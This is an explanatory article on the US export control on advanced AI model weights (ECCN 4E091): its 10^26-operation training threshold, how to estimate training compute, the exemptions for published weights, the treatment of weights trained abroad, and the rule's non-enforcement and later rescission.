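# US Export Controls on AI Model Weights: The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and Its Rescission

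## What the rule controlled and the export law behind it

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. From January 2025 to November 2026, US export regulations listed the weights of certain advanced, unpublished models among the items that need permission to leave the country. The listing, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, was the first US export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on civilian and dual-use items, added it through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned AI chips.

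BIS issued the rule in January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the Government Accountability Office's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Its text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed ECCN 4E091 and most of the rest of the rule, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

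### What weights are

An AI model is a program that runs its input through a series of mathematical operations. As the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the process, developers first choose and arrange the operations (the model's architecture) and write that design into code. The program can now run, but its output is almost meaningless. The program is then trained on large quantities of data, while an optimisation algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts numerical parameters, called weights, that determine how much the result of each operation counts. ECCN 4E091 defined "parameters" as any value learned during training, which includes biases (constants that the model adds to a result) as well as weights in the narrow sense.

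The entry's technical notes give the example of a single layer, without biases, that connects each of I inputs to each of O outputs. This layer has N = I × O learned parameters, one per connection. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it would have a million parameters, and an advanced model has many layers. Training therefore produces a very large set of numbers that ordinary computers can store and copy. These numbers are useless without the matching code, but the code is easier to obtain.

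### Why BIS controlled the weights and not the code

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started from what advanced models might help people do. It relied on the February 2024 threat assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which listed military and intelligence uses, offensive cyber operations, mass surveillance, and lower barriers for non-experts seeking weapons of mass destruction. As an example of the last risk, BIS described a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences that could give protocols and troubleshooting advice to people not trained to design such weapons. These concerns were largely forecasts. BIS wrote that existing models had shown "concerning capabilities" and that technical experts across the government agreed the next generation would significantly reduce the barriers, but it cited no test results with either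 statement.

BIS chose to control model weights rather than architecture and supporting code because developers often document the latter two publicly, and reverse-engineering them may be much easier than training new weights. Producing the weights of an advanced model requires training on vast quantities of data with thousands of advanced chips for several months or more. A government that obtained the architecture and code without the weights would have a program that produces nonsense, and it could not train its own weights without the chips.

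Holding the weights also differs from using the model. Most people use an advanced model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Developers build safeguards into these services to stop the model from helping with, say, a chemical weapon, and a person who has the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore regulated where the weights were and placed no new restriction on apps and APIs. A company in Brazil could keep using an American model over the internet, but the rule restricted its access to the weights themselves.

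Model weights are also easy to copy. If a shipment of chips is diverted, meaning that it ends up with someone other than its approved recipient, that person gets only the chips in the shipment. BIS warned that stolen weights, by contrast, could go "anywhere in the world instantaneously". A terrorist organisation that obtained them might have the model's full capabilities permanently, and further copies would be hard to stop. BIS concluded that even one case of diversion carried an extreme risk. For most of the world, it made refusal the default response to licence applications.

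The reasoning is sound within limits, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that adversaries cannot train comparable models, which depends on their access to chips. The second is that a model's value lies in its weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged, however, that proprietary algorithmic advances had allowed developers of closed models to get more capability from the same computing resources. Those methods are know-how, and ECCN 4E091 did not list them. Licence requirements also have limited effect on theft, because thieves would ignore them. BIS partly addressed this problem by attaching security conditions to the storage of weights abroad.

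BIS wanted to delay the spread of each generation of models, rather than prevent it permanently, so that there would be time to understand the risks and develop safety measures before the weights spread. It assumed that foreign developers would keep producing more powerful models, which would make controls on anything behind the frontier ineffective. It also worried that stricter controls could keep foreign firms from finding beneficial uses that American firms would miss, and could stop American developers from storing their models abroad, which they might need to do to serve customers there well. The rule did not control published weights, because BIS judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks for the time being.

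### The chip controls around it

Most of the rule dealt with the chips used to produce model weights. BIS had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and to a wider set of countries since October 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world, with different terms for three groups of destinations. Companies based in the United States or in one of 18 listed allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally still obtain chips in those places without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. Arms-embargoed destinations, including China, remained under the existing strict rules. Every other country was allocated 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing capacity, for 2025 to 2027. That equals about 165,000 chips at 4,800 units each, one of the thresholds at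 which the control began. Small orders could go through without an individual licence, and data-centre operators that accepted security requirements could apply for a validated status with larger quotas.

### How the Export Administration Regulations work

The legal basis for the rule is the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018 as part of a defence authorisation act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites it as the basis of its principal powers in rulemaking documents such as *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The Act authorises the President to regulate exports and directs the Commerce Department to carry out most of the work. According to GAO, the department may maintain a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and may require licences for them. It also has sole responsibility for investigating civil and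 criminal violations and for enforcement. The power also covers reexports, which move an item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which pass it to a different user or use within one foreign country.

BIS exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The EAR are best known for controlling dual-use items, which section 730.3 (as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile) defines as items with both civil applications and applications related to the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. They also cover purely civilian items and some purely military items that do not warrant control under the State Department's arms regulations.

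"Subject to the EAR" is a phrase about jurisdiction and no more. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the part of the EAR that defines their scope, it describes:

- every item in the United States, and every item of US origin wherever it is;
- foreign-made items that contain more than a permitted share of controlled US content;
- certain items made abroad with specified US technology or software, or in plants that depend on it.

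The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover published information and software, the results of fundamental research, or anything that another agency exclusively controls. An item that is subject to the EAR needs a licence only if another provision requires one. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List are called EAR99, and exporters can send many of them to most places without a licence.

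An ECCN is the five-character code for an entry on that list. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology (an A would mean equipment and a D software), and the last three digits identify the entry.

| Part of the entry | Its function | Content in ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Describes the controlled item | Parameters of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations |
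| Reason for control | Gives the policy ground | Regional stability; anti-terrorism |
| Country scope | Shows where each ground creates a licence requirement | Regional stability: all destinations. Anti-terrorism: Iran, Syria, North Korea |
| Licence exceptions | Indicates which standing permissions are available | License Exception AIA only |
| Technical notes | Define the terms of the heading | What counts as a parameter and as an operation |
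| Notes | Set out exclusions | Published weights, some models built on them, and models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one |

To find out whether an export needs a licence, the exporter normally checks the reason for control in the item's entry against the destination on a country chart in the regulations. If a licence is required, the exporter must have one or qualify for an exception; the encyclopedia article *Export Administration Regulations* gives this as the first of the EAR's general prohibitions. The result usually varies by country. For the less powerful tier of controlled AI chips, ECCN 3A090.b, the regional stability ground applied only to certain groups of countries, so the same chip could need a licence for one buyer and not for another. For ECCN 4E091, exporters did not need to check the chart because the ground applied to every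 country, including Canada and the United Kingdom. Separate provisions in part 744 of the EAR can require a licence because of who the recipient is or how the recipient intends to use the item.

When an export requires a licence, the exporter can apply to BIS, which reviews the application under a licensing policy. The regulations set this policy in advance, and it may favour approval or refusal. A licence exception is a standing permission for a defined class of exports, and an exporter who meets all its conditions need not apply for a licence. License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) was important for model weights because the licence requirement applied worldwide. Without the exception, an American developer would have needed a licence even to place a covered model in its own data centre in Norway.

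### The order of questions

Whether a particular transfer of weights broke the rule depends on five questions, and it saves work to take them in this order.

1. Were the weights covered? This depends on how much computation went into training the model and, for a model trained abroad, on whether US law reached it through the equipment used.
2. Had the developer published them? Published weights are outside the EAR, and the strongest published model also affected which closed models the entry covered.
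3. Was there an export? Sending the file to another country is the plain case. Giving a foreign colleague access to it inside the United States is less plain.
4. Was the export authorised, by a licence or by License Exception AIA?
5. Was the control in force on the date? For some eighteen months the text remained in the regulations while the Commerce Department declined to enforce it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that rescinded it, confirms that enforcement never took place.

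A reader who already knows the date can start with the fifth question, because ECCN 4E091 did not exist before January 2025 and no longer existed from 19 November 2026.

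## Which weights were covered: training compute and place of training

ECCN 4E091 covered a model's weights if the model had taken 10^26 or more operations to train, unless one of the exclusions tied to published models applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's heading for the entry reads "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Technical notes define the terms in single quotation marks. The heading sets no conditions on the model's capabilities, purpose or file size.

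BIS wanted to control the most capable models, and it used training computation as a proxy for capability. It relied on research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. BIS wrote that, for a fixed architecture, more computation goes with better performance. Developers of advanced models also set a "compute budget" before training, so they know roughly in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold, whereas its capability can't be tested until it exists. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

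### "10^26 or more" or "more than 10^26"

Law firms described the threshold in two ways. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts it at more than 10^26 operations, and Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* puts it at 10^26 or more. Both versions come from the preamble of the Federal Register notice, where the Bureau of Industry and Security explains its reasons. The overview of the new control uses "more than", and the description of the entry itself uses "or more".

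The correct threshold is "10^26 or more" operations, because that is the wording of the entry, which became part of the Code of Federal Regulations. The preamble only explains the entry. The difference between "10^26 or more" and "more than 10^26" affects only a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, and no developer can count that precisely.

### What counts as an operation

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. AI researchers usually call these floating-point operations, or FLOP, after the format in which computers store the numbers. Under technical note 2 to the entry, the count includes operations in pre-training and all later training, such as fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to shape its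 behaviour. Collecting and curating the training data does not count. Running the finished model for customers does not count either, because it is not training.

The training compute total is cumulative. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 1.5 × 10^25, the pre-trained weights are below the threshold, but fine-tuning brings the total for the final weights to 1.05 × 10^26, which is above it. By the same logic, an intermediate copy saved when a run had reached only 6 × 10^25 operations would not be covered, although the notes do not discuss that case.

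Under technical note 2, the count is the number of operations that all the training steps require, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This seems to mean that the count depends on the mathematics of the model, not on how a data centre ran it. If so, when developers discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, the repeated work does not count. The note also makes no adjustment for numerical precision. Many chips process 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit numbers, but a multiplication is one operation in either format.

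The entry sets no minimum number of parameters, and any value learned during training is a parameter, so even part of a covered model's weights would fall under it. The same is arguably true of an adapter, a small file of extra weights that some kinds of fine-tuning add to a model without changing the original weights.

### Estimating the count

The technical notes' example of a single layer with N parameters leads to the formula most researchers use. For each piece of training data, the program multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N in total. This is the forward pass. Training then works backwards through the layer to find out how much each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes 4N operations, twice as many, because it has to calculate one set of corrections for the weights and another to pass to the layer before.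 Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and D pieces of data cost:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The formula works reasonably well for large language models because most of their arithmetic happens in layers of this kind.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

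6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the computation behind AI models, gives the same figure. It is 38% of the threshold. To reach 10^26, Meta would have had to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens. (Meta also published the weights, so they were outside the control in any case.)

A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes out on the other side:

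6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

This result is only 2% above the threshold, and the formula is not accurate to 2%. A developer in this position would need to count the training operations properly, using the model's design and training records.

Outsiders often do not know how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on, but they can estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the percentage of that speed achieved in training, and the length of the run. For example, 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of top speed. At 30%, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold. The developer knows this percentage, but an outsider usually has to guess it.

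### Where the formula goes wrong

The largest errors come from mixture-of-experts models. These models divide many of their parameters into groups, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The other experts' parameters are not used for that token, so N should be the number of active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model above used only 100 billion parameters for each token, its training would have taken about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the first result. A person who knows only the total parameter count of such a model can easily misjudge whether it exceeds the threshold.

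The formula also omits attention, the step in which a language model compares tokens with one another. Attention adds little computation when the model handles short passages but a good deal when it handles very long documents at once, so 6ND underestimates the computation for models trained on long texts.

Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count. In this stage the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Generating the attempts takes about 2N operations per token. If a developer generates four tokens for every token it trains on, generation takes 8N operations against 6N for training, and the formula omits more than half of the work.

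It is not certain that the computation used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning counts. Technical note 2 covers "all steps in the pre-training and subsequent training process", which would naturally include generating attempts. But technical note 3, on model-generated data, counts the generation only when that data makes up more than a tenth of the training. A developer close to the threshold could argue that note 3 applies because it is more specific. This uncertainty matters more as developers use more of their computation for reinforcement learning.

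Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies also run many experiments to choose a training method before they commit to a long run. The heading refers to the operations used to train the model itself, so experiments that produced other, discarded weights do not seem to count, even if they contributed much to the final model's quality.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model generated. A developer could use it to get around a computation threshold by training a large model, having it write training material for a smaller one, and then exporting the smaller one, whose own training fell below the threshold. Technical note 3 addresses this with a three-step calculation that adds some of the first model's operations to the second model's total.

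1. Check whether more than ten percent of the training operations involved unpublished data that a single model generated. If not, add nothing.
2. If so, add the operations that the generating model used to produce the data.
3. If the generating model's weights are also unpublished, add the operations that went into training it.

Suppose a small model's own training took 4 × 10^25 operations. A larger model, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, used 2 × 10^24 operations to generate some of the small model's training data. The developer has not published that data.

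| Share of the small model's training on generated data | Larger model's weights | Total for the small model | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Unpublished | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| 15% | Published | 4.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 15% | Unpublished | 1.22 × 10^26 | Yes |

In the last row, the small model is covered, but the larger model that helped to train it is not, because the larger model's own total is only 8 × 10^25. The threshold measures accumulated computation, which is a poor guide to capability here, since the small model may well be the weaker of the two.

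Technical note 3 treats all versions of a generating model as one, so a developer could not stay under ten percent by dividing the work among several copies. If several unpublished models generated the data, the developer counts only the training operations of the model with the largest total. A shared ancestor's operations count only once toward a model's total, as when model A helped to train models B and C, and both helped to train model D.

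It is unclear how to treat two unrelated models that each account for six percent of the training. Neither passes the ten percent test for a single model, but the sentence about multiple models could mean that their shares add up to twelve percent. The note also applies only to unpublished data, so a developer that published the generated data would avoid the addition altogether, even if it kept the generating model secret.

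### Weights trained abroad

Weights produced in the United States were subject to the EAR from the start, even if a foreign customer had rented the data centre. For weights produced elsewhere, the AI Diffusion Rule added section 734.9(l), a foreign direct product rule. Such rules extend US export law to items made abroad with US-controlled technology or equipment.

Section 734.9(l) applied when three things were true:

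- the weights met the description in ECCN 4E091;
- a plant outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, had produced them;
- that plant or component was itself subject to the EAR and appeared in one of nine listed classifications, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers and other equipment containing them.

The plant is a data centre and the major components are its chips and servers, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in the preamble. The provision applied to weights going anywhere in the world.

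The connection to the United States could be indirect. An AI chip made in a foreign factory can be subject to the EAR because the factory used certain US technology, software or equipment. Weights trained on such a chip then became subject to the EAR too. A German company that trained a model in Munich with 2 × 10^26 operations on these chips would have produced weights under US jurisdiction, even if it had no American staff, investors or customers.

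Jurisdiction did not always mean that the company needed a licence. BIS stated that the licence requirements were the same as for weights trained in the United States, so they depended on where the weights went and who received them. If the Munich company kept the weights in its own data centre and gave them to nobody, it had nothing to apply for. (Section 734.9(l) contains what looks like a drafting error here. For the policy on reviewing licence applications it sends the reader to section 742.6(b)(10), which deals with chips, although the preamble places the policy for weights in section 742.6(b)(14).)

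A note to the provision extended it to weights further trained or modified after the initial training, including by fine-tuning or quantization (storing each weight with fewer digits to make the file smaller and the model faster). According to the preamble, a developer such as the Munich company might otherwise have trained its model on US-controlled chips, fine-tuned it briefly on other hardware, and argued that the result was a new product of the uncontrolled hardware. BIS made clear that the later hardware would not change the model's status.

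The provision did not reach weights trained abroad entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction. BIS considered this a small gap. It wrote that training above 10^26 operations was not possible without advanced chips and related equipment, and that many foreign developers of advanced models used chips made directly with US technology for this training. However, BIS did not claim that all of them did, and a country with enough advanced chips of its own could have produced weights that section 734.9(l) did not cover. The provision is harder to apply to data centres that mix controlled and other chips, because the text requires that a listed plant or major component produced the weights but does not set a minimum share of controlled chips.

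### Models of 2025 and 2026

ECCN 4E091 may not have covered any released model in January 2025. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data with estimated training compute above 10^26 operations. BIS had intentionally set the threshold above the models that companies already stored around the world.

Except for Grok 4, the estimates below come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Grok 4 figure comes from a later summary in which Epoch AI calls that model's training run the largest known.

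| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence | Side of the 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10^26 | Not given | Above |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | Above |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Probably above |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | Probably below |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | High precision, but training was unfinished | Below |
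| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative | Probably below |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | Below |

Only the two Grok models are clearly above the threshold. Epoch AI gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, which includes the threshold. It inferred the figure for GPT-4.5 from the model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models whose training computation it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would be enough to move GPT-4.5 above the threshold. The list gives no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI does not infer their training computation from test scores because both are reasoning models, which use extra computation when they answer.

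If the trend at the time had continued, many more models would soon have crossed the threshold. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It projected that around 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that its models crossed the 10^26-operation threshold more slowly. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, released data on their training in December 2026. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies use a measure of pre-training to agree on limits. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new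 performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

The statement is better evidence than any outside estimate because Anthropic has the training records, but it does not name the models on each side. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, which brings it close to the count in technical note 2. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26, and that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it. Nesov had earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 and lowered that estimate after Kaplan's statement. He is an informed outsider, but the size of that correction shows that such guesses can be far off.

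Even a model that Anthropic counts as below 10^26 operations could have been above that threshold under ECCN 4E091, because of the rule on synthetic data. Nesov suggested that Opus 4.8 might have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 had generated unpublished data for more than ten percent of Opus 4.8's training, technical note 3 would have added the operations used to train Mythos 5 to the total for Opus 4.8. Whether Anthropic did this is not public. To classify a model, a developer therefore needed to know the computation in its own training run, which other models had produced the training data, how much of the training used that data, and how much computation had gone into training those models.

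The threshold was also an unreliable guide to capability. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

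## The exemption for published weights and the threshold tied to it

Weights that anyone could download and pass on were outside ECCN 4E091, even if the model had taken far more than 10^26 operations to train. Published technology is outside the EAR, and Note 1 to the entry repeated this exclusion for model weights. A company could post a model trained with 10^27 operations on a public website without asking BIS, but if it kept the weights unpublished, it needed a licence to send them to a Brazilian company.

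The Bureau of Industry and Security described the exemption as consistent with its "general practice". It cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, on whether the government should restrict, monitor or promote open weights. The report's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* section advises against restrictions "at this time". NTIA recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights later.

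BIS also gave its own reasons. Open weights let small research groups study model safety and defences against cyberattacks. They also let small companies build products that need expertise the leading developers lack, such as translation applications. Governments and independent researchers can examine an open model's risks for themselves.

BIS gave up little control by exempting published weights in January 2025, because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Exempting an open model at the frontier would be much harder to justify, because a terrorist organisation could download it. BIS wrote that the government would keep monitoring the risks, but the exemption had no upper limit, so BIS would have had to amend the regulations to control such a model.

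### What "published" means

Section 734.7(a) of the EAR, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, defines unclassified technology or software as published when it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and posting on a public website.

Section 734.7 keeps some encryption software and certain computer files for making firearms under export control even after they are published. BIS could have tried to add model weights to these exceptions, although that would have raised constitutional objections.

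Most of the current wording comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). The bureau's FAQ with the same title explains how to apply it. Neither document mentions model weights, so applying them to AI requires some analogy.

Weights are clearly published if anyone can download them for free from a public website and share them. The developer may still own the copyright, because BIS does not count copyright as a restriction on dissemination. The developer also does not need a licence to upload the weights, even to a server abroad, because the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public.

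Weights are harder to classify when the download is gated and the licence is restrictive. The gate alone may not stop them from counting as published. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a conference can be open even if it charges a reasonable fee and selects attendees for their technical competence, as long as all technically qualified members of the public are eligible. By analogy, weights could count as published even if people had to fill in a form that the developer routinely approved, but not if the developer gave the weights only to chosen partners.

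The terms of the licence matter more. A ban on using the model for surveillance still leaves people free to pass the weights on. If the licence bans giving the file to anyone else, it restricts dissemination, and the weights would probably not count as published even if thousands of people had them. Such a ban overlaps with copyright, which BIS disregards, but that is a poor reason to disregard the ban, because the same argument would apply to most confidential documents. Some licences allow people to share the weights only with others who accept the same terms. These weights probably count as published if anyone can accept, but the 2016 documents do not deal with the case.

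Offering a model through an API does not publish its weights, because users receive only the model's answers. The weights remain closed however many people use the API.

### Sending material to editors and co-authors

Researchers often need to send work abroad before it is public. Section 734.7(a)(5) treats a submission as published if the sender intends the information to become publicly available once someone accepts it for publication or presentation. The submission can be a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge". It can go to:

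- co-authors, editors or reviewers of journals, magazines, newspapers or trade publications, in any country;
- researchers conducting fundamental research, meaning research whose results are ordinarily shared broadly and which is free of proprietary or national security restrictions;
- organisers of open conferences and similar gatherings.

An employee of an AI company could therefore send a draft paper to a co-author in India without a licence if the company had agreed to its publication. The same provision could arguably cover weights that the authors planned to release with the paper. It would not cover weights that they planned to keep closed and sent only so that reviewers could check the results, because the authors must intend to publish the information they send.

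An employee probably could not rely on a private intention to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a similar case, in which a corporate scientist wants to discuss unpublished laser research with a Vietnamese colleague. The results are subject to the EAR if the company's review allows it to withhold them, but not once the company has cleared them and the scientist is free to publish and intends to. BIS gives this answer under the separate exclusion for fundamental research, but it would be odd if an employee could avoid it by calling the colleague a co-author.

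If a journal rejects the paper and the authors abandon it, they no longer intend to publish, and later transfers may need authorisation. Earlier transfers would probably remain lawful, because BIS applies a decision to restrict publication only to future exports, at least for fundamental research.

### How open models could raise the threshold

Note 2 to ECCN 4E091 extended the exemption for published weights to some closed models. BIS argued that if everyone can download a powerful model, nobody has a reason to divert the weights of a weaker one. The note therefore exempted closed models that took less computation to train than it would take to match the best published model. The comparison has four steps.

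1. Find the most advanced published model, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do).
2. Work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Call this number M.
3. Count the operations used to train the closed model, following the technical notes.
4. If the closed model's total is less than M, its weights are not controlled.

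The heading of the entry already left out models below 10^26 operations, so the exclusion made a difference only if M was higher than that:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and M

M is the number of operations other people would need to match the best published model, which can differ from the number used to train it. M is lower than that number if the developer trained the model wastefully, and higher if the developer used an unusually efficient method and kept it secret. The best published model could therefore have raised the threshold even if its own training took fewer than 10^26 operations.

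Suppose the best published model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, and the best published methods could match it with half as many. M is then 2 × 10^26.

| Closed model | Training operations | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10^25 | No | Below 10^26 |
| B | 1.5 × 10^26 | No | Above 10^26 but below M |
| C | 2.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Above M |

Model C is covered even though it took less computation than the published model.

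Now suppose researchers publish a better training method, and matching the same published model takes only 10^26 operations. Without a further provision, M would fall and model B would come under control, although model B had not changed. To give exporters certainty, the last sentence of Note 2's main paragraph provides that the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so M stays at 2 × 10^26.

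The note is less clear about what happens when someone then publishes a stronger model. Suppose matching it would take 6 × 10^26 operations with the old methods and 3 × 10^26 with the new one. The reference to the most efficient published methods suggests M is now 3 × 10^26. But the note's last sentence could mean that better methods never reduce M, which would make it 6 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations would be covered under the first reading but not the second. The first reading seems better, because the second requires a cutoff date for deciding which methods count, and the note does not give one.

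Note 2 also fits its purpose imperfectly. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the note compares models by the number of operations used to train them. A developer with efficient secret methods could use fewer than M operations to train a closed model stronger than any public one. BIS knew that developers of closed models had such methods. The stronger model would be excluded from control even though it would be well worth stealing, while a weak model whose training wasted a lot of computation could remain controlled.

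The note does not limit the comparison to American models, so a Chinese company could raise the threshold for developers in the United States by publishing the strongest open model.

### Finding out whether Note 2 applied

Note 2 gave two ways to determine whether a model was excluded, and a developer could not do so just by running its own benchmarks.

The first was self-classification, in which the developer decided for itself how the entry applied. It could do this only by relying on guidance published by BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (a government body that evaluated advanced models) and the Department of Energy, "should such opinions have been published", in the note's words.

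The second was a classification request. Section 748.3(f), which the rule added, allowed developers to ask BIS to confirm that ECCN 4E091 did not cover a model because its training had used fewer operations than Note 2 required. If BIS agreed, the developer would need neither a licence under that entry nor License Exception AIA.

BIS left the choice of benchmarks open. Note 2 refers to an "aggregate" of them, while section 748.3(f) refers to an "average". An average is one kind of aggregate, but an aggregate could also give some tests more weight than others. If one published model was best at programming and another at scientific questions, the choice of benchmarks or their weights could decide which model counted as the most advanced, and so change M.

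A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations would have been unwise to export it based on its own estimate of M, because the estimate could have been wrong. If the estimate was right, the exclusion might still have applied, since the note does not expressly require a BIS decision.

### Published models that someone trains further

Companies often take a published model, train it further on their own data and keep the result closed. Note 1 left the new weights outside the control if the additional training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25 in the preamble, but the figure in the entry is binding.

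A model that exceeded the allowance lost this exclusion, but it was controlled only if its total, including the original training, reached 10^26 operations. The table assumes that M is below 10^26, so the allowance is 2.5 × 10^25.

| Published model's training | Additional training | Total | Within the allowance? | New weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^25 | No | No |
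| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| 9 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | No | Yes |

It is unclear what the 25 percent is a share of. "Note 2" most naturally means the note that sets M, in which case the allowance is a quarter of M. It could also mean technical note 2, which defines "operations", and then the allowance would be a quarter of the computation used to train the published model. The fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25 supports the first reading because it is a quarter of 10^26, so under that reading the allowance would always be a quarter of the effective threshold.

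The difference could be large. In the earlier example, the published model took 4 × 10^26 operations and M was 2 × 10^26. The allowance for further training would be 5 × 10^25 operations on the first reading and 10^26 on the second.

A company also could not stay within the allowance by splitting the training into several small rounds, because under the note, all the additional training used to derive the model from published weights counts toward it. If the company published an intermediate version, however, the count would seem to restart from that version.

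### Whether leaked weights are published

If an employee or a hacker posts a company's closed weights on a public website without the company's permission, anyone can download them, but it is unsettled whether they count as published and are therefore no longer controlled.

The wording of section 734.7(a) suggests that weights posted online without their owner's consent count as published. It refers to availability to the public, does not require the owner's consent, and lists posting on a public website as an example. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excludes information in patents because export controls cannot restrict access to something that anyone can obtain and pass on, and the same reasoning applies to these weights. BIS even allows researchers to export papers whose release breaks an agreement with a government sponsor, although they may face penalties under other laws.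 Unlike an employee who posts a company's weights, however, those researchers are releasing their own work.

The AI Diffusion Rule's guidelines for data centres with validated status end with an exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The general definition of "published" does not contain the word "intentional", and only its provision on submissions to editors and others mentions the sender's intention. One could argue that BIS wrote "intentional" when it wanted to exclude leaks, so leaked weights must count under the general definition, or that the word shows BIS understood publication to be intentional.

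Neither argument is strong, because the word "intentional" has a simpler explanation. The guidelines required data centres to protect weights against theft. Without that word, an operator that lost a customer's weights might have claimed the exemption excused its poor security.

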